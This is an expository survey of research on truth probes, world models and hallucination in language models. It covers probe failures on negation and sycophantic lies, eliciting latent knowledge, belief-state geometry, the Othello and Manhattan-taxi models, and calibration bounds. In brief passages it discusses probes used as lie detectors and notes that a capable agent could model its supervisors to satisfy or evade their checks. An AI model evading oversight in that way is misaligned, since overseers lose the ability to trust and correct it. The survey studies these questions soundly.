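A probe that classifies "The city of Paris is in France" as true should also classify "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as true. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found in early work that Azaria and Mitchell's probes did not generalize to such negations. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) examined this failure across the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4 onward, probes trained on ordinary statements about cities were almost perfect on new statements of the same kind. On negated statements, probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they reliably labeled true statements false and false ones true.

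Such a probe seems to detect whether the city and the country belong together. The one-layer model would make the same mistake, because it only checks whether the answer matches its memory of the subject. In the middle layers of Llama, the probes began to work on negated statements too. At layer 7, a direction that flips under negation accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth, and a direction that doesn't flip accounted for about 10%. The two were about equal by layer 12, and in later layers the direction that doesn't flip accounted for more. The model apparently finds the match first and takes the "not" into account later.

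More capable models also seem to represent truth more consistently. Bao and colleagues trained probes on ordinary statements about six topics and tested them on negated versions. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, worked on four in Llama-3.1-8B, and worked on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is lenient because 0.5 is chance level.

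### Directions that do not transfer

Probes also have trouble when checking a statement takes several steps. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82. For arithmetic, probes trained on expressions with one operation did much worse on expressions with two or three. Changing the prompt also affected the probes. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the probe's direction almost perpendicular to the one without the question.

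*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem with a related property, whether a model's own answer to a question is correct. Across seven datasets, probes transferred between sets of general-knowledge questions but mostly failed to transfer between these and questions about biology or mathematics. A probe trained on six of the datasets did not work well on the seventh.

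Models may still have a general truth direction despite these failures. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) point out that a probe trained on a single domain may mix general features with domain-specific ones. They tested Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on statements whose truth depended on definitions, facts, logic, ethics or a work of fiction. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

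The same probes barely beat chance (AUROC of about 0.55) on sycophantic lies, in which the model gives up its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. Transfer to these lies was better in base models, though still weak. A probe trained on every kind of example, including sycophantic lies, did well on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence that a general direction exists.

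The joint probe could succeed without a shared feature, because in a space with thousands of dimensions one direction can be the sum of several unrelated directions. Azizian and colleagues found that adding up probes trained on separate tasks worked about as well as training one probe on all the tasks together. Transfer between the five kinds of statement is therefore better evidence of a shared feature than the joint probe's success. Whether or not the model has a shared feature, someone using a probe as a lie detector cannot assume it will catch a kind of lie missing from its training data.

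### Statements that are neither true nor false

A probe with only two labels must label every statement true or false, even if the model has no information about it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested 16 models on statements about invented things, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Even after they added a method that let standard probes abstain when uncertain, the probes often confidently labeled these statements true or false.

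The one-layer model shows how such an error could arise. If neither the city nor the country appeared in its training data, its memory contributes nothing for either. No leftover terms lengthen the vector, so the statement looks the same as one that matches the model's memory.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad instead trained separate detectors for true, false and neither, and combined them into one probe, which performed better on new topics than the standard probes. The directions for true and false were not exact opposites, so they did not form a single line from false to true. The models also had a distinct signal for statements that were neither. This signal may partly reflect how strange the invented names look, and the researchers say they still need to check whether such names are a good substitute for real facts that a model doesn't know.

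### A model may represent the truth without saying it

A probe can sometimes detect errors in a model's answers. Bao and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B answer trivia questions 20 times each, and 55% of the answers were right. A probe trained only on simple statements accepted 80% of the answers. Of those it accepted, 64% were right, compared with about 20% of those it rejected. Since base models are usually well calibrated on trivia, how often the model gives each answer may provide some of the same information. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes stronger evidence from Hadas Orgad and colleagues, who found that a model may encode the correct answer while generating a wrong one.

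Role-play more clearly separates what a model says from what it represents as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures such as Darwin. The model adopted the character's identity in every test, but truth probes showed little change in how it represented the facts. The prompt lowered the probe scores of false claims that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves", less than those of similar claims that the character would have rejected. Some kinds of fine-tuning changed the scores more.

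It is less clear how far models use their truth directions. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad shifted activations along several of these directions and found that this affected the probability of the correct word more than the probability of a random word. The effect was weakest for the direction from the simplest probe, which takes the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. Ying and colleagues found that shifting activations along a direction specific to one domain made the model more confident in correct answers, while shifting them along a general direction made performance slightly worse. The direction most useful for detecting falsehoods may therefore play little part in how the model produces its answers.

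### Truth or what people believe

Even a probe that passed all these tests might detect something other than truth. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows when people can't check the answer. If developers train a reporter to answer questions by reading another model's internal state, the reporter could learn to translate what the model knows, or it could learn to work out what a person would believe. The two strategies give different answers only where people's beliefs are wrong, and there the training labels would be wrong too.

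The pretraining loss adds to this problem because it rewards a model for predicting what people write. In the co-occurrence argument, the "true" answer is the one that most often follows a subject in the training text. If most documents repeated a misconception, the one-layer model would memorize it, treat a document that corrected it as unreliable, and become less confident about that document's other facts. Bao and colleagues accept that their probes probably capture an overlap between widely held beliefs and objective facts. Sturgeon and colleagues add that probes may track how coherent a statement is or how likely it is to appear in text.

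The results on fiction fit this interpretation. Ying and colleagues' probes treated statements such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" much like facts about the real world. Both kinds of statement agree with what texts on the subject say.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether training favors correct answers when errors are equally common. It trained small transformers from scratch on mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that copied these frequencies would give the correct solution 50% of the total probability assigned to it and the possible errors. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59%, but smaller models showed no preference for it. When all errors of a given type followed the same false rule, the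 share was between 44% and 49% at every size, and most of the shortfall from 50% came from the wrong solutions being slightly shorter.

In another experiment, the correct solution had a small advantage over a single false rule of a different design, so a false rule can be consistent and still be at a disadvantage. These models are also tiny by current standards. Still, the results suggest that minimizing the loss does little to prevent errors that form a regular pattern, as popular misconceptions often do.

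Minimizing the loss may not always favor the majority view. People who correct one misconception are probably right about other things more often than average, so a model that tracks which sources are reliable might distinguish expert opinion from popular opinion. A probe could then find what experts believe. This would be more useful than finding popular opinion, but it would not help with the questions that matter most for supervising a model that knows more than people do, which are those that experts get wrong or cannot answer.

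Existing experiments can hardly distinguish truth from informed belief, because most use facts that people already know, such as the locations of cities. A better test would train a model only on texts written before a discovery, then probe it on claims that the discovery overturned. If the probe classified those claims as false, the model must have inferred something true that its training texts contradicted.

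A model trained to predict text benefits most from representing what is true, and not only what people believe, when the text records what happened instead of what someone thought. To predict a program's printed output, for example, the model has to represent what the program does, because knowing what most people would expect it to do helps little.

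## World models inside next-token predictors

A world model is an internal representation of the state and rules of whatever produces the data. In a transcript of a board game, the state is the position on the board, and the rules determine which moves are legal and how each one changes the position. In a taxi's route, the state is the current intersection, and the rules are the street map. Researchers use the term for three properties that differ in strength.

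| Strength | Test | Example for taxi routes |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A probe can read the state off the model's activations. | The probe finds the current intersection. |
| Used | Changing the encoded state changes the output to match. | After an edit that "moves" the taxi, the model predicts turns that suit the new intersection. |
| Portable | The model applies the state and rules to new tasks. | The model finds a way around a closed street. |

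A model's predictions may not depend on a decodable state, just as its answers may depend little on a truth direction. Or the model may use the state only on familiar inputs.

### Why an ideal predictor needs the hidden state

A predictor can safely treat two histories alike if they imply the same probabilities for all future text. Otherwise, treating them alike will eventually produce wrong probabilities and raise its loss. An ideal predictor must therefore compute something equivalent to grouping histories by the probabilities they imply for future text. Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield proved a formal version of this in 2001, as part of a theory of prediction called computational mechanics.

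The text often leaves the current state uncertain. The predictor then needs a belief state, which is the probability of each possible hidden state given the tokens so far. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move. The example repeats a cycle of three tokens: a 0, a 1 and a random bit. The hidden state is the position in the cycle.

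Someone who starts reading at an unknown point gives each position a probability of 1/3. If the first token is a 1, it cannot be the fixed 0. The fixed 1 always produces a 1 and the random bit does so half the time, so their probabilities are now 2/3 and 1/3. The process then moves on, which means that the next token is the random bit with probability 2/3 and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. In general, if η is the row of current probabilities, the new belief after token x is

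η′ = ηT(x) / (sum of the entries of ηT(x)).

The entry of T(x) in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j.

| Tokens seen | Next is the fixed 0 | Next is the fixed 1 | Next is random | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
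| 100 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The next token has the same probabilities after 10 as after 01. But if that token is 0, the one after it is always 1 in the first case and 0 in the second. The two openings are equally common, so a predictor that treated them as the same would give even odds at that point and have a loss of 0.69 nats, while an ideal predictor would have none. A model trained only to predict the next token therefore still benefits from keeping track of distinctions that matter only later.

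The argument applies only to distinctions that affect the text. Infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same text, and minimizing prediction loss does not favor the one that produced it. Shai and colleagues expect transformers to represent beliefs about the smallest such model.

### Belief states in transformers

To test this, Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on the output of hidden Markov models with three to five states. For one process with three states, they plotted each possible belief state as a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. The points form an intricate fractal, which can be predicted from the theory without looking inside the transformer. A linear map from the 64 activations in the final layer closely reproduced this fractal. They fitted the map to 20% of the inputs, and the fractal still appeared on the other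 80%. It disappeared when they shuffled which belief state went with which input.

Another process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same forecast for the next token. The distances between the transformer's representations matched the distances between belief states (R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) much better than they matched the distances between next-token forecasts (0.31). The full arrangement of belief states appeared only when the researchers combined the activations from all layers. They did not test whether the transformers used these representations, so the results establish only the weakest kind of world model.

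In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six ordinary language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They prompted them with sequences of 20,000 letters, formatted like "F Q V F Q", from 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of which they designed for the study. The language models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then leveled off. From that point, linear probes could recover the belief states, with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99 for every combination of language model and hidden Markov model.

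The language models also used these representations. Predictions became much worse when the researchers overwrote the encoded belief with an unrelated one, but stayed about as good after their other edits to the same part of the activations. But the models did not use everything they encoded. The output of the main model, Qwen3.5-9B, was typically about as accurate as a forecast based on only the last three to five letters. For most combinations of model and process, a linear readout trained on the activations predicted the next letter better than the model did. The researchers also chose processes that the models could predict well, so the results don't show how often belief states appear when prediction is harder.

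Natural language is a much harder case. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) objects that a transformer that models belief states in a toy language may not do so in a real one. Shai and colleagues write that a full belief state for natural language, or even for a board game, would need more dimensions than a model's activations have. A language model could therefore store only a compressed version, and the theory does not yet predict what that version would keep.

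### How a model can predict well without the state

The proof that an ideal predictor needs the hidden state applies most directly to recurrent networks. These read one token at a time and carry forward a fixed-size summary, so anything they need later must be in that summary. A transformer can look back at every earlier token whenever it makes a prediction, so it could work out the relevant facts each time and never hold a complete state in one place. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious", and cite a hand-built transformer that perfectly predicts the process with two random bits but doesn't represent its belief states linearly. So a low loss does not require linear belief states, though training tends to produce them.

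Real models also only approximate the ideal. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that, in a world with a finite number of states and fixed rules, a model has recovered all the rules if its set of possible next tokens is exactly right after every history. But a model can be nearly right about the next token and still represent almost nothing about the state.

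Their example is a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A move is illegal only if the column is full. A model that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 ignores the board, yet its moves are legal in more than 99% of positions. If the players also choose at random among the open columns, its loss is also close to the minimum. Keeping count of the disks would lower the loss only near the end of the game.

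Models with the same loss can differ internally. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) used a cross-entropy loss to train transformers to fill in hidden words, rather than predict the next word, in sentences from an artificial grammar. They trained linear probes to identify the grammatical symbols that had generated each sentence. They compared a normally trained model with one that had an extra training objective designed to make the probes less accurate, and with a hypothetical lookup table whose only internal representation is the list of correct probabilities.

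| Model | Loss | Probe accuracy, task A | Probe accuracy, task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Spoiled training | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The lookup table has the lowest possible loss and the least useful representations, so normal training made the hidden structure more accessible than the loss required. The researchers attribute this to stochastic gradient descent, which they prove favors "flat" solutions, where small changes to the parameters barely affect the loss. They also found that flatter models had higher probe accuracy. A world model may therefore come free with the whole training procedure rather than with low loss alone.

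### Othello

The best-known evidence for world models comes from the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, now known as Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of earlier moves, without giving it the board or the rules. Small neural networks trained as probes could still read the board position from its activations. When the researchers changed the encoded position, the predicted moves changed to fit it, which suggests that the model used this encoding to make its predictions. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues showed that linear probes were enough if they labeled each disk as the current player's or the opponent's, instead of as black or white.

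Vafa and colleagues reexamined two of the Othello models with stricter tests that cover sequences of many moves. The compression test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state. The distinction test uses histories that lead to different states, and checks whether the model recognizes continuations that are legal after one but not the other. A model trained on artificially generated games did well on both tests. A model trained on championship games did poorly on both, although the two models had looked similar on earlier tests. When the researchers replaced some of the models' moves with other legal ones, the model trained on artificial games continued almost perfectly, while the other failed immediately.

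The training data can explain this difference. Championship players avoid most legal moves, so their games contain few of the positions that would reveal a mistaken rule. A model that has learned what good players usually do can predict such games well without tracking every disk.

### The map inside the taxi model

The sharpest disagreement is about a model of Manhattan. Vafa and colleagues converted taxi trips into sequences of an origin, a destination and then compass directions. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They trained separate transformers on shortest routes, on shortest routes with simulated variation in street lengths, and on random walks. A perfect score on the last two tests in the table is 1.

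| Training routes | Top predicted turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, varied | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The model trained on shortest routes was also fragile. Without interference, 99% of its routes were valid. When the researchers replaced 1% of its turns with the legal turn it had ranked lowest, only 66% were valid, and when they replaced 10%, only 6% were. The random-walk model was much more robust, and 51% of its routes remained valid even when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns. But when they tried to draw a map from its routes, they got streets that pointed in impossible directions or crossed over other streets. The researchers concluded that the transformers were "very far from recovering the true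 street map".

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the activations of the same random-walk model and found an accurate map. They could identify 99.6% of intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model used this information, they changed the position encoded in its activations to another intersection, one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 cases, the model then chose the move that led from the new position to the destination. It did so in 8% of cases when they inserted a random intersection and in none when they made no edit.

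The model also encoded how streets connect the intersections. When the researchers inserted an intersection and gave the model a direction, for 76.6% of streets the signal for the correct next intersection grew most. The model separately represented the direction of the destination. When this representation was removed, the model still made legal turns but was much worse at reaching distant destinations.

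This model failed because it sometimes misrepresented its position on the map. It represents thousands of intersections mostly within 244 dimensions, so their signals overlap. On a long ride that is still far from its destination, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can become the strongest. Such situations made up only 0.1% of the model's states on rides like those in training, so errors in them hardly affect the average loss over the training data. They made up 5.4% of its states in the test used to draw the impossible map.

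Strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of test rides with only legal moves from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours from 63.1% to 71.9%. Failures on the compression test came from the difficulty of the long rides it created, not from the model's map. The researchers checked 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same place, and the model had encoded the right intersection for both routes in every pair, including the 94 that failed the test.

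A model can thus have a faithful map and still behave unreliably. But this does not apply to the models trained on shortest routes, whose maps were far weaker.

| Training routes | Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | Intersections where position edits usually work | Street connections decoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 12.7% | 14.9% | 23.5% |
| Shortest, varied | 17.1% | 16.9% | 12.2% |
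| Random walks | 99.6% | 94.0% | 89.2% |

The first column is a stricter measure than the average probe accuracy Vafa and colleagues reported, which was above 90% for all three models. The random-walk model also had nearly three times as much training data as the model with varied shortest routes, so the type of route may not explain the whole difference. All three models almost always predicted legal turns, so you couldn't tell from a low error rate on familiar routes which of them had learned the map.

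Beckmann and colleagues also found that intersections with the same legal turns had similar representations. This similarity probably appears early in training because it helps the model predict legal turns before it can tell individual intersections apart. Later, when the model mistakes one intersection for another, the turn it predicts is often still legal. The same pressure that leads a model to merge states can therefore make a detailed world model more robust.

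### Orbits without Newton

A portable world model would help with tasks that the original training did not include. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning models on small amounts of data from new tasks that depend on the same hidden state.

Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999). They then fine-tuned it to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the masses of the planet and the sun and inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. The transformer's force predictions were poor. When the researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit these predictions, it found a different, meaningless formula for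 each of five samples of solar systems. The program recovered Newton's law every time from the predictions of a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

The orbit model did not need Newton's law to achieve a low loss. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and a model that fits an ellipse to earlier positions can predict later ones accurately. The force on a planet also depends on its mass, but mass has almost no effect on the planet's path around the sun, so the training text gave the model little information about mass and little reason to represent it.

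*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure partly to how the researchers had turned positions into tokens. They had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the transformer had to learn which positions were near each other. It learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of a coordinate had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit looked like a fuzzy cloud. Without accurate distances, the model could hardly compute gravity.

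Liu and colleagues instead gave transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training to make long predictions stable. The transformers learned to fit ellipses when they had a long context, but developed representations of Newtonian forces when the context was limited to the most recent positions. Training can therefore lead a transformer to represent a physical law, but low prediction error doesn't guarantee it, because both methods can predict an orbit.

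Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello. They randomly labeled each board position 0 or 1, fine-tuned models on a few examples, and checked whether the models gave the same label to different move sequences that led to the same board. A transformer pretrained on Othello did so about as consistently as one with no pretraining (scores of 0.70 and 0.71), but it was worse at telling different boards apart (0.62 against 0.84). It tended to treat boards with the same legal next moves as the same. Another pretrained network, fine-tuned to output the whole board, often got disks wrong but still got the set of legal moves right.

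Architecture affected scores on a simpler task, tracking an agent that moves along a line of five positions. On the test of whether a model treats equal states alike, a pretrained LSTM, a type of recurrent network, scored 0.78 and a transformer scored 0.48. Three other designs that carry a running summary also beat the transformer. The transformer may have done worse because it can reread the history and so has less need to maintain a state, but the designs differ in other ways too.

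A poor result on these tests doesn't prove that the model lacks the state, because fine-tuning may fail to use a state that the model already has. The random-walk taxi model shows how a model can have an accurate map and still apply it badly. But a world model that the model can't apply is of limited use to someone who wants to rely on the model in a new situation.

### Agents that must contain a world model

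Another argument starts from what a system can do rather than from its training loss. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an observer can reconstruct the rules of an agent's environment from the agent's choices across enough goals.

The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, and fixed probabilities for what each action does. The agent must be able to reach every state from every other. Goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal with up to n steps, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another particular state, the estimate obtained from the agent's choices is off by at most

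√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.2, the maximum error is 0.11 for goals with 51 steps and 0.035 for goals with 501. The bound approaches zero as the goals get longer, even for an agent that fails often.

The proof recovers probabilities from the agent's choices between bets. Suppose an action succeeds 30% of the time, but we don't know that number. With its first move, the agent commits to one of two goals for 20 tries of the action, either succeeding at most k times or succeeding more than k times. An ideal agent picks the likelier goal, which is "more than k" for every k up to 5 and "at most k" from 6 onward. The switch at 6 gives an estimate of 6/20, or 30%. Repeating this for every state and action gives the complete rules.

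Real agents won't be competent at every goal, so the researchers also tried a simplified version of the method on agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the method still recovered accurate rules when the average failure rate was low.

The theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal while its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities. In an earlier theorem, from 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt considered changes in the environment instead of the goal. They proved that an agent able to adapt to a sufficiently large set of such changes must have learned a causal model. If two quantities always vary together, an agent can often pursue its goals without knowing which one causes the other, but it needs to know once something interferes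 with one of them.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the main result to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below 1/2, and to worlds that the agent can't fully see. The second extension shows how little "containing" a world model can mean, because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. In that case the agent can achieve the best possible result by moving almost entirely at random, and only its first choice between two bets reflects the true probabilities. The result also depends on stating goals in terms of the hidden states. If the goals concern only what the agent observes, the agent can be optimal without knowing anything about the underlying world.

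These theorems have little relevance to base models, which continue text and have no goals of the required kind. They are more relevant to agents produced by later training. The theorems also assume the broad competence that the experiments on orbits and detours were designed to test. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove the agent's policy contains a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

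### Why a world model does not make a system safe

The evidence for decodable world models is strongest for games, maps and artificial processes with a few clear rules, and in several cases there is evidence that the model also uses them. Portable world models appear less reliably and depend on the variety of the data, the architecture and how developers present the data. Ordinary pretraining text is more varied than taxi routes, which should help, but nobody can write down the true state of most of what it describes and check the model against it.

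We could learn little about a system's aims even from a portable world model. In the random-walk taxi model, Beckmann and colleagues could set the compass to north or south, and the taxi followed that direction using the same map. A more accurate map would have made it better at reaching any destination, including a dangerous one. Richens and colleagues point out more generally that an accurate world model can support good plans for any well-defined objective. A capable agent may also model its supervisors, and knowing what they check would help it satisfy or evade them.

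A world model can still help people supervise a system. Richens and colleagues note that several safety proposals need an accurate model of the environment to check an agent's plans before it acts, and they suggest extracting one from the agent itself. But reading the state correctly doesn't guarantee a correct action. When Beckmann and colleagues repeated the test behind the impossible map of Manhattan, they decoded the taxi's current intersection with 99% accuracy, and the taxi still made an illegal move on 8.5% of rides.

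## What the same loss does not give: true statements and good conduct

Knowledge of the world helps a model predict text, but the loss favors a true statement only where it is the more likely continuation. A well-trained base model therefore invents details its training text doesn't establish and repeats errors its training text contains.

### Why a calibrated model invents facts

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a model that predicts text well must make things up at a certain rate, even if its training text contains no errors. The theorem concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule can determine, such as what a particular person ate for lunch last Tuesday. It assumes that the training documents are independent samples and that each states at most one such fact.

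If 20% of the training documents state a fact that appears in no other document, about 20% of new documents will also state a fact that the training text lacks. This is because a new document is like a training document that we take out and compare with the rest. Alan Turing devised this estimate.

A model with a low loss has to assign about 20% of its probability to these new facts. If it assigned them none, the first document containing one would make its loss infinite. The model can't distinguish true unseen claims from false ones, so it has to spread that probability over all the plausible claims, and nearly all plausible claims about a stranger's lunch are false. About 20% of the documents the model writes will therefore contain an invented fact.

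The exact bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ S − M − 300 × (facts / possible falsehoods) − 7/√n.

S is the share of the n training documents whose fact appears only once, and M is the model's miscalibration. A model is calibrated in this sense if the claims it generates with probability z appear, on average, in a fraction z of real documents. For a perfectly calibrated model trained on a million documents, with 200,000 facts that appear once and a million possible falsehoods for every fact, the bound is 0.2 − 0.0003 − 0.007, or about 19.3%.

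The proof also assumes that unseen claims are, on average, about equally likely to be true. This assumption fails for arithmetic and anything else a model could work out from a pattern, so the theorem gives no reason to expect errors there. It also doesn't explain invented references to books and articles, a well-known kind of hallucination, because most publications appear in many catalogs and web pages. Kalai and Vempala suggest that models may invent references because their capacity to memorize is limited.

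If half of the facts in posts about who ate what and where appeared only once in the training data, about half of a calibrated model's posts of this kind would be false. More data may not help much, because in many collections the share of items that appear exactly once stays roughly constant as the collection grows.

### From writing text to judging it

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument to models that answer prompts and to other kinds of error. It shows that writing valid text is at least as hard as recognizing it. Take a mixture of texts, half of them valid texts from the training distribution and half of them plausible errors chosen at random. A language model can sort the mixture by accepting every text to which it gives a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid texts,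 then

error rate when writing ≥ 2 × (error rate when sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ.

Here δ is the difference between the total probability the model gives to the accepted texts and the share of real text they make up.

The proof splits twice the sorting error into the share of valid text that the model rejects plus the share of possible errors that it accepts. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model's total probability of writing an accepted error is at least the accepted share of all errors. The share of valid text that the model rejects is within δ of the probability that it gives to all rejected texts. Each rejected text has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so at most |V|/|E| of that total belongs to valid texts, and the rest belongs to errors. Adding the lower limits for accepted and rejected errors gives the bound.

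Suppose a model always gives the right birthday for 80% of the people it is asked about and gives all 365 dates equal probability for the rest. There are 364 wrong dates per person, so the threshold is 1/364. For the remaining people, each date has probability 1/365, which is below the threshold, so the model rejects every date, including the right one. It misclassifies 20% of the valid half of the mixture, or 10% of the whole. Since δ is zero, the theorem implies an error rate of at least 2 × 0.10 − 1/364 = 19.7%. The actual rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or 19.9%.

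The older bound could not cover this case, because its term with the factor of 300 would be 0.82. The newer paper proves a version for arbitrary facts, which does cover it. If 20% of 100 million training examples state a fact that appears only once, every calibrated model will be wrong at least 18.0% of the time, and some efficient method will be wrong at most 20.1% of the time.

Kalai and colleagues expect δ to be small after pretraining for the same reason that Błasiok and colleagues expect calibration. If we multiply the probabilities of all the accepted texts by a common factor and rescale, the loss changes at a rate of exactly δ as the factor moves away from 1. So unless δ is zero, some factor slightly above or below 1 lowers the loss. The same easy correction that makes a base model calibrated also keeps it guessing at birthdays. A small δ is a weaker condition than full calibration,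 since it concerns a single threshold.

The theorem also covers errors that a better model would avoid. A trigram model, an old design, predicts each word from only the previous two. After "out of", it makes the same prediction whether the correct continuation is "her mind" or "his mind", so it is wrong at least half the time when the two are equally common. Over ten trials, the newer language model DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled out the word and found the single D. Unlike the birthdays, the number of Ds follows from information the model already has.

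### Abstaining escapes the bound

Kalai and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A system that answered some questions using a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to all others, would never hallucinate. This is consistent with the bound because the system would predict text badly, with a large δ.

Under cross-entropy, abstaining raises a model's loss when the text goes on to state the answer. Suppose the text gives a birthday the model doesn't know. If the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates, its loss is 5.9 nats. If it gives "I don't know" a probability of 99% and divides the other 1% evenly among the dates, its loss is 10.5 nats. A calibrated model abstains as often as writers do in the same context, even though it can lack the answer much more often than they do. For example, the author of an obituary usually knows the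 date of birth, so a calibrated model would rarely abstain there, even when it doesn't know the date.

A model can invent a birthday without being overconfident. If it gives each date a probability of 1/365 and is right once in 365 times, it is semantically calibrated. A single sampled answer doesn't show this uncertainty, but several samples can. In three attempts, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for the birthday of the researcher Adam Kalai, even though the prompt asked it to answer only if it knew.

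Fine-tuning can teach a model to abstain, but it usually makes the model somewhat less well calibrated as a predictor of text. Kalai and colleagues attribute much of the remaining hallucination to benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know".

### Misconceptions that a better predictor copies better

So far the training text has contained only true statements. Real text also contains popular errors, and a model that lowers its loss by learning to predict them can become less truthful. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) defines an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is likely under the training distribution. The benchmark has 817 questions, in areas such as health, law and superstition, that some people would answer incorrectly because they hold false beliefs.

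The best model in the original study was the largest version of GPT-3, given a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. It avoided false statements on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person. Evasive answers such as "No comment" counted as truthful. Only 21% of the model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87% of the person's.

Larger models were generally less truthful. The largest model in one family was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 answered that you get seven years of bad luck, while the smallest gave a true but unhelpful answer about what mirrors are.

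Suppose 60% of the documents that answer a question repeat a misconception and the other 40% correct it. A model that assigns the two answers these probabilities has a lower loss than one that gives each 50%. Lin and colleagues had the models they tested write the most probable next token at every step instead of sampling. This way, the model with the lower loss would repeat the misconception nearly every time, even though it gives the correct answer a probability of 40%.

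TruthfulQA exaggerates the problem for GPT-3, because 437 of its questions were selected by discarding drafts that the largest GPT-3 model consistently answered correctly. But larger models in other families also did worse than smaller ones, and larger models did better on control questions that had the same form but involved no misconception. The misconceptions therefore seem to cause most of the difficulty.

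Those scores are from 2021 models, and Kalai and colleagues report that fine-tuning has since reduced errors of this kind. But the pretraining loss has not changed, and Krestnikov's experiments suggest that it does little to prevent errors that form a regular pattern.

### Alignment by default

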